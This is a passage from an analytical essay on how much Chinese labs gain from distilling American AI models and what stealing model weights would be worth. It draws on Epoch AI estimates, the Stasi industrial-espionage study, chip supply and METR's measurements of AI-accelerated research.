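The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in February, and Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter. After the September advisory, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply to ABC News (*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance.

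Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports a fuller answer from the commerce ministry. The ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

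The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. But a general defence of distillation doesn't address the American complaint, which is about using false accounts to distil a competitor's model without permission. For the value of theft, though, only the amount the follower gained from distillation matters, whether or not it had permission.

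### How much computing power distillation saves

Epoch AI has roughly estimated the gain, using several pieces of evidence. One comes from DeepSeek, which trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 worked examples from R1, or roughly four billion tokens. The table shows how R1 and the smaller models did on AIME (a high-school mathematics competition), MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (hard science questions). Active parameters are the numbers a model uses to produce each word.

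| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student achieved most of R1's score on all three tests. The smallest kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its science ability as measured by GPQA, where guessing among the four possible answers would score 25%. Judging by MATH alone would therefore overstate how much of R1's ability distillation passed on.

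Epoch AI finds the same problem when it converts the scores into computing power. Distillation saved several times the initial training compute on GPQA, but roughly hundreds of times that compute on MATH. A saving that depends so heavily on the test is a poor measure of a model's general ability, so Epoch AI also looked for broader comparisons. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers had made other improvements too, so distillation accounts for at most that sixfold saving. OpenAI's mini models may be several times smaller than the originals, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons.

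Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold. It doubts that the saving reaches tenfold, which was roughly the disadvantage in computing power that many Chinese developers faced. If a company has a tenth of the leader's computing power and distillation makes it go four times as far, the company still competes as if it had 40% of the leader's.

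These figures may overstate what a company could gain by distilling Claude. DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could see all of R1's reasoning, whereas an outsider sees only what Anthropic chooses to show. The R1 experiment is therefore closer to distillation by a thief who has the weights than by a customer with an account.

### Why reinforcement learning may matter more

Lambert and Beren Millidge, an AI researcher at Zyphra, both think people overestimate distillation. Their main argument is about reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage late in training, when the model has to learn from its own attempts at problems. If it trained on Claude's attempts instead, it would get feedback on choices it would rarely have made itself. Lambert points out that producing the model's own attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, and a follower can't get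 them from another company's model.

Millidge describes distilled data as mostly a "cold start" for reinforcement learning. A model that never solves a problem never gets a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. A few thousand good examples can get it to succeed sometimes, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further. Developers can also get started without distilled data. If a model solves a problem only once in a hundred attempts, its developer can have it try five hundred times and train it on the five or so correct answers. This works but takes more computing power. DeepSeek even trained a version of R1 with no examples of reasoning, and the resulting model could still reason, though it was less efficient and somewhat odd.

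Millidge adds that American laboratories buy similar data by paying companies such as Scale and Mercor to hire experts who write out solutions to problems. Chinese laboratories get much the same data from Claude for less money, and Millidge thinks they could hire Chinese experts if they had to.

That may be hard. Millidge says he does not know how developed the Chinese data industry is, and the blog Interconnected reported, after recent visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, that it barely existed. One team had tried local suppliers and given up because the quality was poor. The blog still predicted that a cut-off would be only a temporary setback, since building a data industry is much easier than building the machines that print the most advanced chips.

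The author also thought that labs inside large technology companies had enough data of their own to need distillation much less than independent labs such as Moonshot. Anthropic later accused Alibaba, one such company, of running the largest distillation campaign it had measured. So either Alibaba's data isn't a good substitute for Claude's reasoning, or distillation is so cheap that even a company with plenty of data finds it worthwhile, in which case Alibaba would lose little by stopping.

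Anthropic's September disclosures weaken the argument from reinforcement learning in another way. Millidge says the hardest parts of that stage are building enough varied practice tasks and marking the answers reliably. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop its practice tasks, and Z.ai used it to write tasks and judge other models' answers. So even if Claude's own attempts are useless for reinforcement learning, Claude can still help a developer with both.

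Lambert partly answered this in July, saying that models are unreliable graders, that the strongest ones cost too much to use at this stage, and that the known cases involved very few exchanges. The last point now looks outdated, at least for DeepSeek. The first two still seem reasonable, and a developer could also use a good open-weight model for much of this work.

Lambert's other evidence is that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Teams building open models have had trouble switching to stronger teachers, and a student sometimes gets worse after training on another model's outputs. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer moves into a new area, such as the advanced physics problems on which American models were far ahead. He expects distillation to keep getting less important as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

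A distilled model can also outperform the model it learned from. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was better than the larger Opus, largely, he thinks, because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. His example counts against a claim that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made in September, that China could "never get ahead" because it distils American models.

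Benchmark scores can't separate what a laboratory gained by distilling from what it gained through its own engineering. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Washington think tank SCSP, therefore warns that "convergence does not establish causation". Figures that SCSP read off a chart of Epoch AI's index show the American lead shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the distillation campaigns from at least late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before then, and the gap grew while the campaigns were under way. It might have grown more without them, and some laboratories may have started earlier, but the timing doesn't suggest that distillation was the main cause of the narrowing.

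Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, supports sanctions on companies that distil by fraud, but concludes that stopping them would slow Chinese progress without ending it. This seems about right, because distillation saves followers money and gets them into new areas faster, but they would probably find other ways to get most of these benefits. The agencies' word "core" is too strong for the evidence they have published.

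### Whether blocking distillation makes theft more attractive

Distillation reduces the value of stealing a model because it helps a follower build something similar sooner. If the leader blocks distillation, the follower slows down and theft saves more time. How much more depends on how heavily the follower relied on distillation. In the table, the lead is six months, theft takes three months, and the follower moves at the leader's old pace as long as it can distil.

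| Follower's pace without distillation | Catch-up time | Time saved by theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 6 months | 3 months |
| 0.9 | 6.7 months | 3.7 months |
| 0.7 | 8.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 9 months |

If Lambert and Millidge are right, the follower is in one of the first two rows, and blocking distillation barely affects the incentive to steal. If the American agencies are right, the follower is probably in one of the last two. So the officials who consider distillation most important have the most reason to worry that blocking it will encourage theft. They recommend, for example, that American companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers to make the data less useful, but a follower with a stolen copy of the model would get unaltered answers.

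Z.ai provides the best evidence of what a laboratory does when its distillation is blocked. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it tried to distil Fable's hacking skills. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards made the results so much worse that Z.ai gave up, and its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Z.ai had no need to consider stealing weights while a competitor was selling access to a model nearly as good.

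That case doesn't show what would happen if every leading developer blocked distillation successfully. A state might then steal weights for its laboratories, and the public might never hear of it. But most laboratories would probably try other legal or semi-legal methods first, such as hiring experts, distilling open-weight models, or spending more on reinforcement learning. A start-up that loses its Claude accounts also can't order an intelligence agency to steal Anthropic's weights.

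The argument is stronger for models that a developer never sells, though distillation can still help a rival match them indirectly. Lambert says that frontier laboratories use internal models to produce training data for the ones they release, so a follower that distils a released model may also pick up some of the internal model's abilities. Anthropic's June letter similarly claimed that Alibaba's campaign would help China reach the level of Mythos Preview, which Alibaba couldn't buy. But a follower that learns from Opus still has to do its own research to get from Opus to Mythos Preview, while a thief with Mythos Preview's weights would not. If developers respond to distillation by withholding more of their best models, the gap between released and unreleased models will grow, and stealing the unreleased ones will become more valuable.

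## What a follower can do with stolen weights

The estimates so far assume that a thief can use a stolen model as well as its developer could. But a rival that is far behind may lack the chips, the staff or the know-how to do so. A wider gap would then increase the time that theft could save but reduce the share of it that the thief gets. Nobody has measured this for AI, so the best evidence comes from Cold War spying.

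### What East Germany gained from its spies

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied what East Germany gained from the informants that its secret police, the Stasi, ran in the West between 1970 and 1989. The Stasi's database of what these informants sent lists 189,725 items, each with the date, the informant's code name and keywords describing the contents.

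In an earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) took the 2,000 most common keywords in these records, such as "Microcomputer", "Metallurgy" and "IBM", and worked out which industries they referred to. This let them match 151,627 items to at least one of 16 sectors. About two-thirds of those items concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

They then compared each sector's productivity in East and West Germany, meaning its output from a given amount of labour and capital. After allowing for the initial productivity gap, patent applications and lasting differences between sectors, they found that the gap shrank more over the following three years in sectors that had recently received more information for their size. According to ITIF (2022), an American think tank, the published estimate is that one standard deviation more information narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage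 points.

Glitz and Meyersson tested whether the Stasi had simply sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway. They looked at changes in the flow of information that the Stasi probably hadn't planned, such as when a productive informant stopped reporting, and the estimated effect was, if anything, larger. They also tested whether the same reports predicted progress in 18 other developed countries, which had no access to them, and found that they didn't.

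They concluded that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 version implied a loss of about 6%, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. On either estimate, the spying cost very little compared with its benefits. The 2017 version valued the benefits at about 4.6 billion euros in 1988 alone, while the foreign intelligence service's annual operating budget was around 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks.

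Most of the benefit came from a few items. Stasi evaluators gave their top rating to under 3% of the items they assessed, and those items had by far the largest effect on productivity. A frontier model's weights would presumably have earned that rating.

The information also helped much more in sectors that started out less far behind. Glitz and Meyersson divided their cases into quarters by how far behind the East German sector was at the start. The same amount of information had about three times as large an effect in the closest quarter as in the next one, and six times as large as in the third. It had no statistically detectable effect in the quarter furthest behind. Their explanation is that engineers could turn a stolen document into a working process only if they were already close to Western practice. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity.

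The sectors furthest behind gained the least from each report, although they had the most to learn. This counts against the simple claim that a wider gap always means a larger payoff, but doesn't quite refute it, because the finding concerns only the gain from each report. A sector that is far behind also has more to steal, so its total gain could still be larger if its spies sent it enough useful material.

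*The benefits of industrial espionage*, a Barcelona School of Economics summary of the study, notes that East Germany had a planned economy and faced heavy trade embargoes, and that spying has changed since then. The embargoes arguably make East Germany a better comparison for China, since the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips.

### Why a model differs from a blueprint

In November 1986, the head of the East German optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered manufacturing information and a chip in 1988, but the company still had to learn how to make more of them.

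Modern weapons are harder still to copy. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that these weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China has struggled to bring its jet fighters up to American standards.

Stolen weights are a finished product that the thief can copy for almost nothing. The thief doesn't have to understand why the model works, which even its developer understands only partly. Absorptive capacity should therefore matter less for weights than for documents, though how much less depends on what the thief needs besides the weights.

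### Chips to run the model

China, the rival with the most reason to steal American weights, is short of chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales figures to judge which chips were inside. Their November estimate was equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

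The difference will probably grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

But the size of the largest sites matters more for training a model than for running one. Training a frontier model is easier with many chips in one place, while copies of a finished model work independently, so a thief can spread them across many smaller sites. Total capacity is therefore a better guide to China's ability to run a stolen model, and China's total is much closer to America's. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States.

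China also has far more AI chips than one site holds. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equal in computing power to about 690,000 H100s. OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI. Many of Huawei's chips probably contain parts that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made for a Chinese company acting as Huawei's proxy, in breach of export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that these parts alone gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s.

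Chinese chips are also less of a handicap for running models than for training them. Nvidia's B200 does about 3.3 times as many calculations per second as the 910C, but Epoch AI found that the B200 moves data to and from memory less than twice as fast. Memory speed often determines how quickly a model can answer.

The 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so a stolen three-terabyte model would fill about 24 chips, or about 47 if half the memory is left free for processing requests. At 47 chips per copy, the Inner Mongolian site, which has about 105,000 of these chips in operation, could hold roughly 2,200 copies, each able to handle many requests at once. The site's hardware and buildings have an estimated cost of $6.4 billion, or about $2.9 million per copy.

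That is plenty for an intelligence agency to analyse documents or look for software flaws, and for a laboratory to study the model or distil it. Replacing the models that the Chinese public uses would be much harder. The chips are already in use, partly for services such as ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which has 345 million monthly users. New chips are also scarce. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of chips therefore greatly reduces a stolen model's commercial value to China, but has little effect on its value for spying.

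### What the weights leave out

A thief might get the weights and nothing else. In an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, someone asked whether the thief could then run an unreleased model. One reply pointed out that the file lists the blocks of numbers that make up the model, with their sizes and often informative names, which would reveal much of the design. The thief could find some missing details by trial and error, such as which simple mathematical function the model applies between its layers, but the whole design would have too many possible combinations to find this way.

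Another poster guessed that reconstructing the design could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the developer had used. The same person recalled that getting Google's open-weight Gemma to run properly took a fair amount of work, even with a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code. These are guesses by anonymous posters, but the range makes sense because a thief only has to work out the ideas it doesn't already know. A laboratory close to the frontier would therefore have much less to work out than one several years behind.

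Both people who answered at length thought the problem was unlikely to arise, or would be small if it did. A thief who can copy terabytes of weights can very likely also copy some of the code, which is much smaller. The thief can then run the model without having to work out how from the weights alone.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares what a thief gains from stealing weights and from stealing algorithmic insights. Weights provide "immediate, deployable capability", with no further research. An insight doesn't provide a model, but the thief can apply it to every model it trains afterwards.

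Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to give answers people prefer. A rival that had stolen this method before its publication could have made all its later models much more useful. Insights can also make up for a shortage of chips. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. A rival that stole a year's worth of such progress could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the chips.

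This makes insights particularly attractive to China, but they are only useful to a thief with enough chips, data and skilled engineers to train models. In this respect, insights resemble the documents that East German informants sent home. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think the threat from stolen insights depends more on who the thief is than the threat from stolen weights does.

The two overlap a little, because the weights contain traces of how the developer made them. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with a model's weights from before and after its final training can find public web pages to substitute for the training data. On a news-sorting task, a model trained on randomly chosen text got 65% right, one trained on the selected pages got 80%, and one trained on the real data got 88%, so the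 selected pages provided about two-thirds of the benefit of the real data.

A thief would need both sets of weights to do this, and sorting news articles is far simpler than the tasks that make a frontier model valuable. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), even researchers who have a model's weights often need the training data, or copies of the model saved during training, to learn how training shaped it. A thief who wants to learn the developer's methods would therefore have reason to steal the data and saved copies too.

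### How quickly a stolen model ages

Stolen weights don't improve when the developer releases a better model. A thief who stole Claude Fable 5 on its release in June 2026 would have been two versions behind by the end of November.

Suppose a rival is twelve months behind the leader and gets a stolen model running after three months. At worst, the rival can use the model but learns nothing from it. If its own research continues at the leader's old pace, it will build an equally good model nine months later, and from then on it will be no better off than if it had stolen nothing.

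In the best case, the rival can build on the stolen model as if it had made it. It is then behind by only the three months of progress the leader made during the theft. If it advances at 0.7 times the leader's pace, it loses 3.6 months a year and takes two and a half years to fall twelve months behind again. A rival that already knows most of the leader's methods will be nearer the best case, and one that couldn't have built anything similar will be nearer the worst. Either rival could do better if the stolen model speeds up its research.

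East Germany stole continually but still fell further behind in electronics, computers and office machines, the sector it cared about most. West German productivity in that sector was 376% higher than East Germany's in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 version estimates that the gap would have reached 562% without the spying. The estimate assumes that each stolen item was as useful in electronics as in the average sector. Since electronics was much further behind than average, the estimate may overstate what the spies achieved.

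Stealing can also slow a thief's own research. East German sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the simulation, this cancelled about a quarter of the productivity that East Germany would otherwise have gained from spying. A government that expects its spies to deliver the next model might similarly spend less on its own laboratories, and then have more trouble keeping up if the victim improves its security.

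### A payoff that rises and then falls

The payoff from stealing weights probably rises and then falls as the gap between the leader and the thief widens. With no gap, the thief gains no capability. A wider gap means theft saves more time, but eventually the thief can do so little with the model that the payoff shrinks. Glitz and Meyersson's results directly support only the decline at wide gaps, and only for documents.

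The policy paper *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* uses the East German study to draw a similar conclusion about both ends of the range. It argues that the United States and the European Union wouldn't make gains like East Germany's because they are at the same technological level, and that the poorest countries wouldn't because they lack the skills to use trade secrets. Large gains would require two societies that are about equally able to absorb new technology but whose technology differs enough to make spying worthwhile, a combination the paper describes as rare.

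The table illustrates the pattern with invented figures, assuming that theft takes three months and that the rival moves at the leader's old pace. The payoff is the time saved multiplied by the usable share, which is the part of the possible benefit that the thief can get. For simplicity, the table leaves out the extra time needed to train a model from stolen documents.

| Lead | Time saved | Usable share of weights | Payoff from weights | Usable share of documents | Payoff from documents |
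|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 months | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 95% | 2.9 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 9 months | 90% | 8.1 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 24 months | 21 months | 70% | 14.7 | 15% | 3.2 |
| 48 months | 45 months | 25% | 11.3 | 5% | 2.3 |

The payoff peaks at a lead of twelve months for stolen documents and two years for stolen weights. The actual peaks could be anywhere, but the one for weights should come later, because a thief can run a model without understanding it. The payoff falls only if the share the thief can use shrinks faster than the time saved grows. The time saved more than doubles between a lead of two years and a lead of four, so the usable share would have to drop by more than half for the payoff to fall. That could happen to a rival with hardly any chips or engineers, but being further behind isn't enough to cause it.

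An American company a month or two behind the leader would gain little from stealing its weights. It has the chips and staff to use everything it steals, but it would soon have an equally good model anyway. It would gain more from the theft if it were further behind.

A longer American lead would probably make theft more valuable to China's leading laboratories. They are roughly four to ten months behind on released models and further behind on unreleased ones. They already build and run very large models, so they would recognise most of what they found in a stolen one, although a shortage of chips would limit how widely they could offer it to the public.

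Russia and North Korea have skilled hackers but no frontier laboratory. Stolen weights would help them compete in the AI race less than they would help a closer rival, since they couldn't easily build on the model and would be left with an ageing copy. Being far behind matters much less for spying or hacking, because they would need to run only a few dozen copies, which they could probably afford. A rich country with plenty of chips but few AI researchers would gain more than either because it could use the model throughout its economy, though it would have to steal again to keep up.

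A small criminal group is the least able to benefit from using stolen weights. Even if an insider gave it the weights, it would have to find dozens of advanced chips and people who could run a multi-terabyte model on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who can't use a stolen insight may sell it to someone who can. The same is true of weights, so the group might still steal a model for a buyer who could get more out of it.

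## Whether AI-driven research makes short leads valuable

Once AI models speed up the research that produces the next models, a month of lead represents more work, which the earlier estimates didn't account for. A leader working several times faster than before gets several times as far ahead in a month, and a thief who takes its model may get some of that speed too.

### Fifteen months of work in a three-month lead

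If AI makes a leading developer's research progress five times as fast, a three-month lead at the new pace equals fifteen months of progress at the old pace. A follower still working at the old pace would need fifteen months to reach the leader's current position.

This follower's catch-up speed is one-fifth. If theft takes three months, it saves the follower twelve months, but it would save nothing if the follower moved at the leader's pace. Theft would save this follower time even if the lead were only three weeks.

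The assumption that the follower stays at the ordinary pace is weak, because the follower can use its own models for research. If a laboratory's speed depended only on how good its models were, the follower would go through the same stages as the leader three months later, speeding up at each one, and would reach the leader's current level in three months. Catching up would take fifteen months only if something, such as a shortage of chips, stopped the follower from speeding up.

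A fivefold speed-up can also raise overall progress by less than five times. *AI 2027* applies its speed-up figures only to algorithmic progress, which it says accounts for about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power. If only the algorithmic half ran five times as fast, overall progress would triple, and a three-month lead would equal nine months of progress at the normal rate.

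### Stealing a model that does research

A stolen model that is good at AI research could also speed up the thief's progress. Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes AI research five times faster, and thinks stealing it would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader.

The table continues the example above. The leader keeps working at five times the ordinary pace, the theft takes three months, and the thief gets the model that was the leader's best when the operation began.

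| What the follower does | Ordinary months behind when the theft ends | Ordinary months behind a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't steal | 27 | 75 |
| Steals, but its research doesn't speed up | 15 | 63 |
| Steals, and its research doubles in speed | 15 | 51 |
| Steals, and its research runs five times as fast | 15 | 15 |

Most of the benefit comes from faster research after the theft. The stolen model puts the thief ahead of where it would have been by 12 months of progress at the ordinary pace, and a fivefold speed-up adds another 48 months over the following year. But even in the best case, the thief only keeps pace with the leader. To overtake it, the thief would also need more chips, better ideas or less caution, or the leader would have to slow down.

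### A model of a leader and a follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a mathematical model of this kind of race to ask how long a treaty pausing AI development could last. The model measures capability on a scale where 0 is AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. F is the leader's position on this scale, and F_B is the follower's. The follower's monthly progress is

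dF_B/dt = a e^(γt) φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ max(F − F_B, 0)

The first term is the follower's own research, which starts from a base speed a and grows as the follower gets more chips (γ) and better models for research (φ). The second term is diffusion, the knowledge the follower gets from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month, about 10.6%, so it helps less as the gap narrows.

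Gan separates the calendar lag, which is the lead as defined here, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. The follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower's own research and the diffusion rate stay constant, the ratio between the two is

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. When u is about 3.9, the ratio is 2. Diffusion then provides about 80% of the follower's progress, or 81% in Gan's full model, which also allows for growing computing power and improving models.

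Gan calculated the 81%, rather than measuring it, as the amount of diffusion that would make the six and twelve months consistent. The six and twelve months came from the AI Futures Project, some of whose members wrote *AI 2027*. The results therefore show what follows from one set of assumptions and don't independently support the *AI 2027* scenario.

The twelve-month figure also depends on the leader having stopped advancing. If the leader keeps advancing, which is the usual situation for a thief, the gap stays open and diffusion keeps helping the follower, so the follower reaches the leader's present level in about six months. The table shows this case and some others, calculated with Gan's equations for a theft that takes three months.

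| A follower six months behind | Catch-up time (months) | Time saved by theft (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader carries on | 6 | 3 |
| Leader stops | 12 | 9 |
| Leader stops, and diffusion is half as fast | 15 | 12 |
| No diffusion | 20 | 17 |
| No diffusion, but the follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power | 11 | 8 |
| No diffusion, but the follower has as much computing power as the leader | 4 | 1 |

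The follower in the fourth row is very weak, with its own research equivalent to using 1.7% of the leader's computing power. The fifth row assumes a tenth, which is closer to Epoch AI's figure for many Chinese developers. An unreleased model probably belongs between the first and fifth rows, because rivals can't distil it but may still hear about the methods behind it. The lead is six months in every row, so the results also depend heavily on how much the follower can learn from the leader and how many chips it has.

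In the model, the same lead can also represent very different amounts of progress. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, but covers the second half in about three months. A six-month lag at the end is therefore a capability gap about twelve times as large as at the start. With the same chips, the leader's AI model would make the follower's research about 14% faster at the start and five times as fast at the end, so Banerjee's fivefold speed-up is plausible in this model only late in the race.

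A pause in development can have the opposite effect. Gan assumes that everyone's computing power doubles every six months. If both countries stop developing models for two years, the capability gap stays the same, but the time the follower would need to close it falls from 12 months to 5.7 months. Stealing the leader's model would therefore be worth much less at the end of the pause than at the start, even though nobody had built a better one.

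### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe for making it would do little for China. He worried most about the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, "on the cusp of an intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly builds better AI. Even if China had been far behind, he argued, it could put the model to work at once, and any American lead would vanish.

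He also argued that an American lead of one or two years would leave time to make superintelligence safe, while one or two months would mean a breakneck race. Even a lead of months might give one side a decisive military advantage. On this view, a theft could erase a short lead just when it matters most.

Several of his predictions are now due, or nearly so. He wrote that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended around mid-2026. The public record doesn't confirm a leak on that scale. He also expected American laboratories to be years ahead unless their secrets leaked. The measured lead on released models is four to ten months. That fits his prediction if the secrets did leak, but it isn't evidence of espionage, because copying, distillation and the followers' own research could explain it just as well.

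He claimed that general human-level AI was a real possibility within about three to four years, a period that ends in 2027 or 2028. The most important prediction, that one theft would wipe out the whole lead, is untested because nobody is known to have stolen such a model. Whether it is right depends on how much current models speed up research and whether a thief would get the same speed-up.

### How much AI speeds up research now

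The best evidence on a leading laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, an independent evaluation group, spent eleven weeks working at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling is relative to March 2024 to October 2025 and covers well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

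At twice the old pace, a three-month lead equals six months of ordinary work, or four to nine months across METR's range. That is well short of fifteen months, but enough to affect a decision about whether to steal the weights. A thief would get only part of the speed-up from the weights. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra progress, AI alone makes Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast as before.

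METR's estimate is uncertain. Depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it falls to 1.4 when they include other developers' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other developers, so it evidently thinks rivals would benefit from its methods as well as its weights.

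The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers now produce eight times as much code as before they had coding agents, and that the median employee in a March 2026 survey thought Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output. Anthropic says both numbers probably overstate the gain. Besides writing code, research includes choosing experiments and waiting for the results.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure skill at choosing experiments. They gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting data to train a language model. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments for everyone on a single chip. This separated research judgement from programming skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing.

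Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with this computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. If that continued, a model six months newer would need a quarter as much computing time to reach the same result, and a six-month lead in models that do research would be very valuable.

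The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, a model six months newer would do only about a third better. Jaffe and Sherburn also used problems that were easy to score. When they hid the scoring method on four of them, efficiency fell by roughly half, though the sample was too small to be sure. None of the 540 model submissions they classified introduced a genuinely new idea, but neither did any of the experts'.

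Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. This raised the estimated chance that improving research judgement alone would make AI progress self-reinforcing from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the ability to choose which problems to work on, which they didn't test, improves as fast as what they did test.

A second calculation, based on an economic model, suggests that self-sustaining progress depends heavily on full automation. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only under fairly optimistic assumptions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already speeding up the company's work but that no model can yet fully design and develop its own successor.

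Opus 5.5 is also sold commercially, so a rival can use it for research without stealing its weights. The fivefold case requires an unreleased model that is much better at research than anything a rival could buy or download.

### What limits the thief's speed-up

According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, Aschenbrenner considered computing power for experiments the most important bottleneck on automated research. Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, and some tests need many chips. He suggested ways around this, such as running small tests and spending more effort on avoiding bugs, but the leader could use those too.

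In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed of research. A thief with the leader's model and a tenth of its chips would work at about a third of the leader's pace, which in the fivefold example is 1.6 times the ordinary pace. The thief would still gain from the theft, but would fall behind by about 3.4 months of ordinary research each month, so the lead would grow again.

Running AI models as researchers also takes chips. Epoch AI pointed out in April that laboratories with more computing power can run more copies of the best models on their research, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of chips stays the same. At the time, it thought these gains were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. METR's estimate suggests that they have since become substantial, at least at Anthropic.

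The speed-up may not last, either. *AI 2027* notes that faster research reaches diminishing returns sooner. If the leader made a decade's worth of discoveries in a few weeks and then ran out of easy ones, followers could catch up while its progress slowed. Such a slowdown is probably not imminent, since Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

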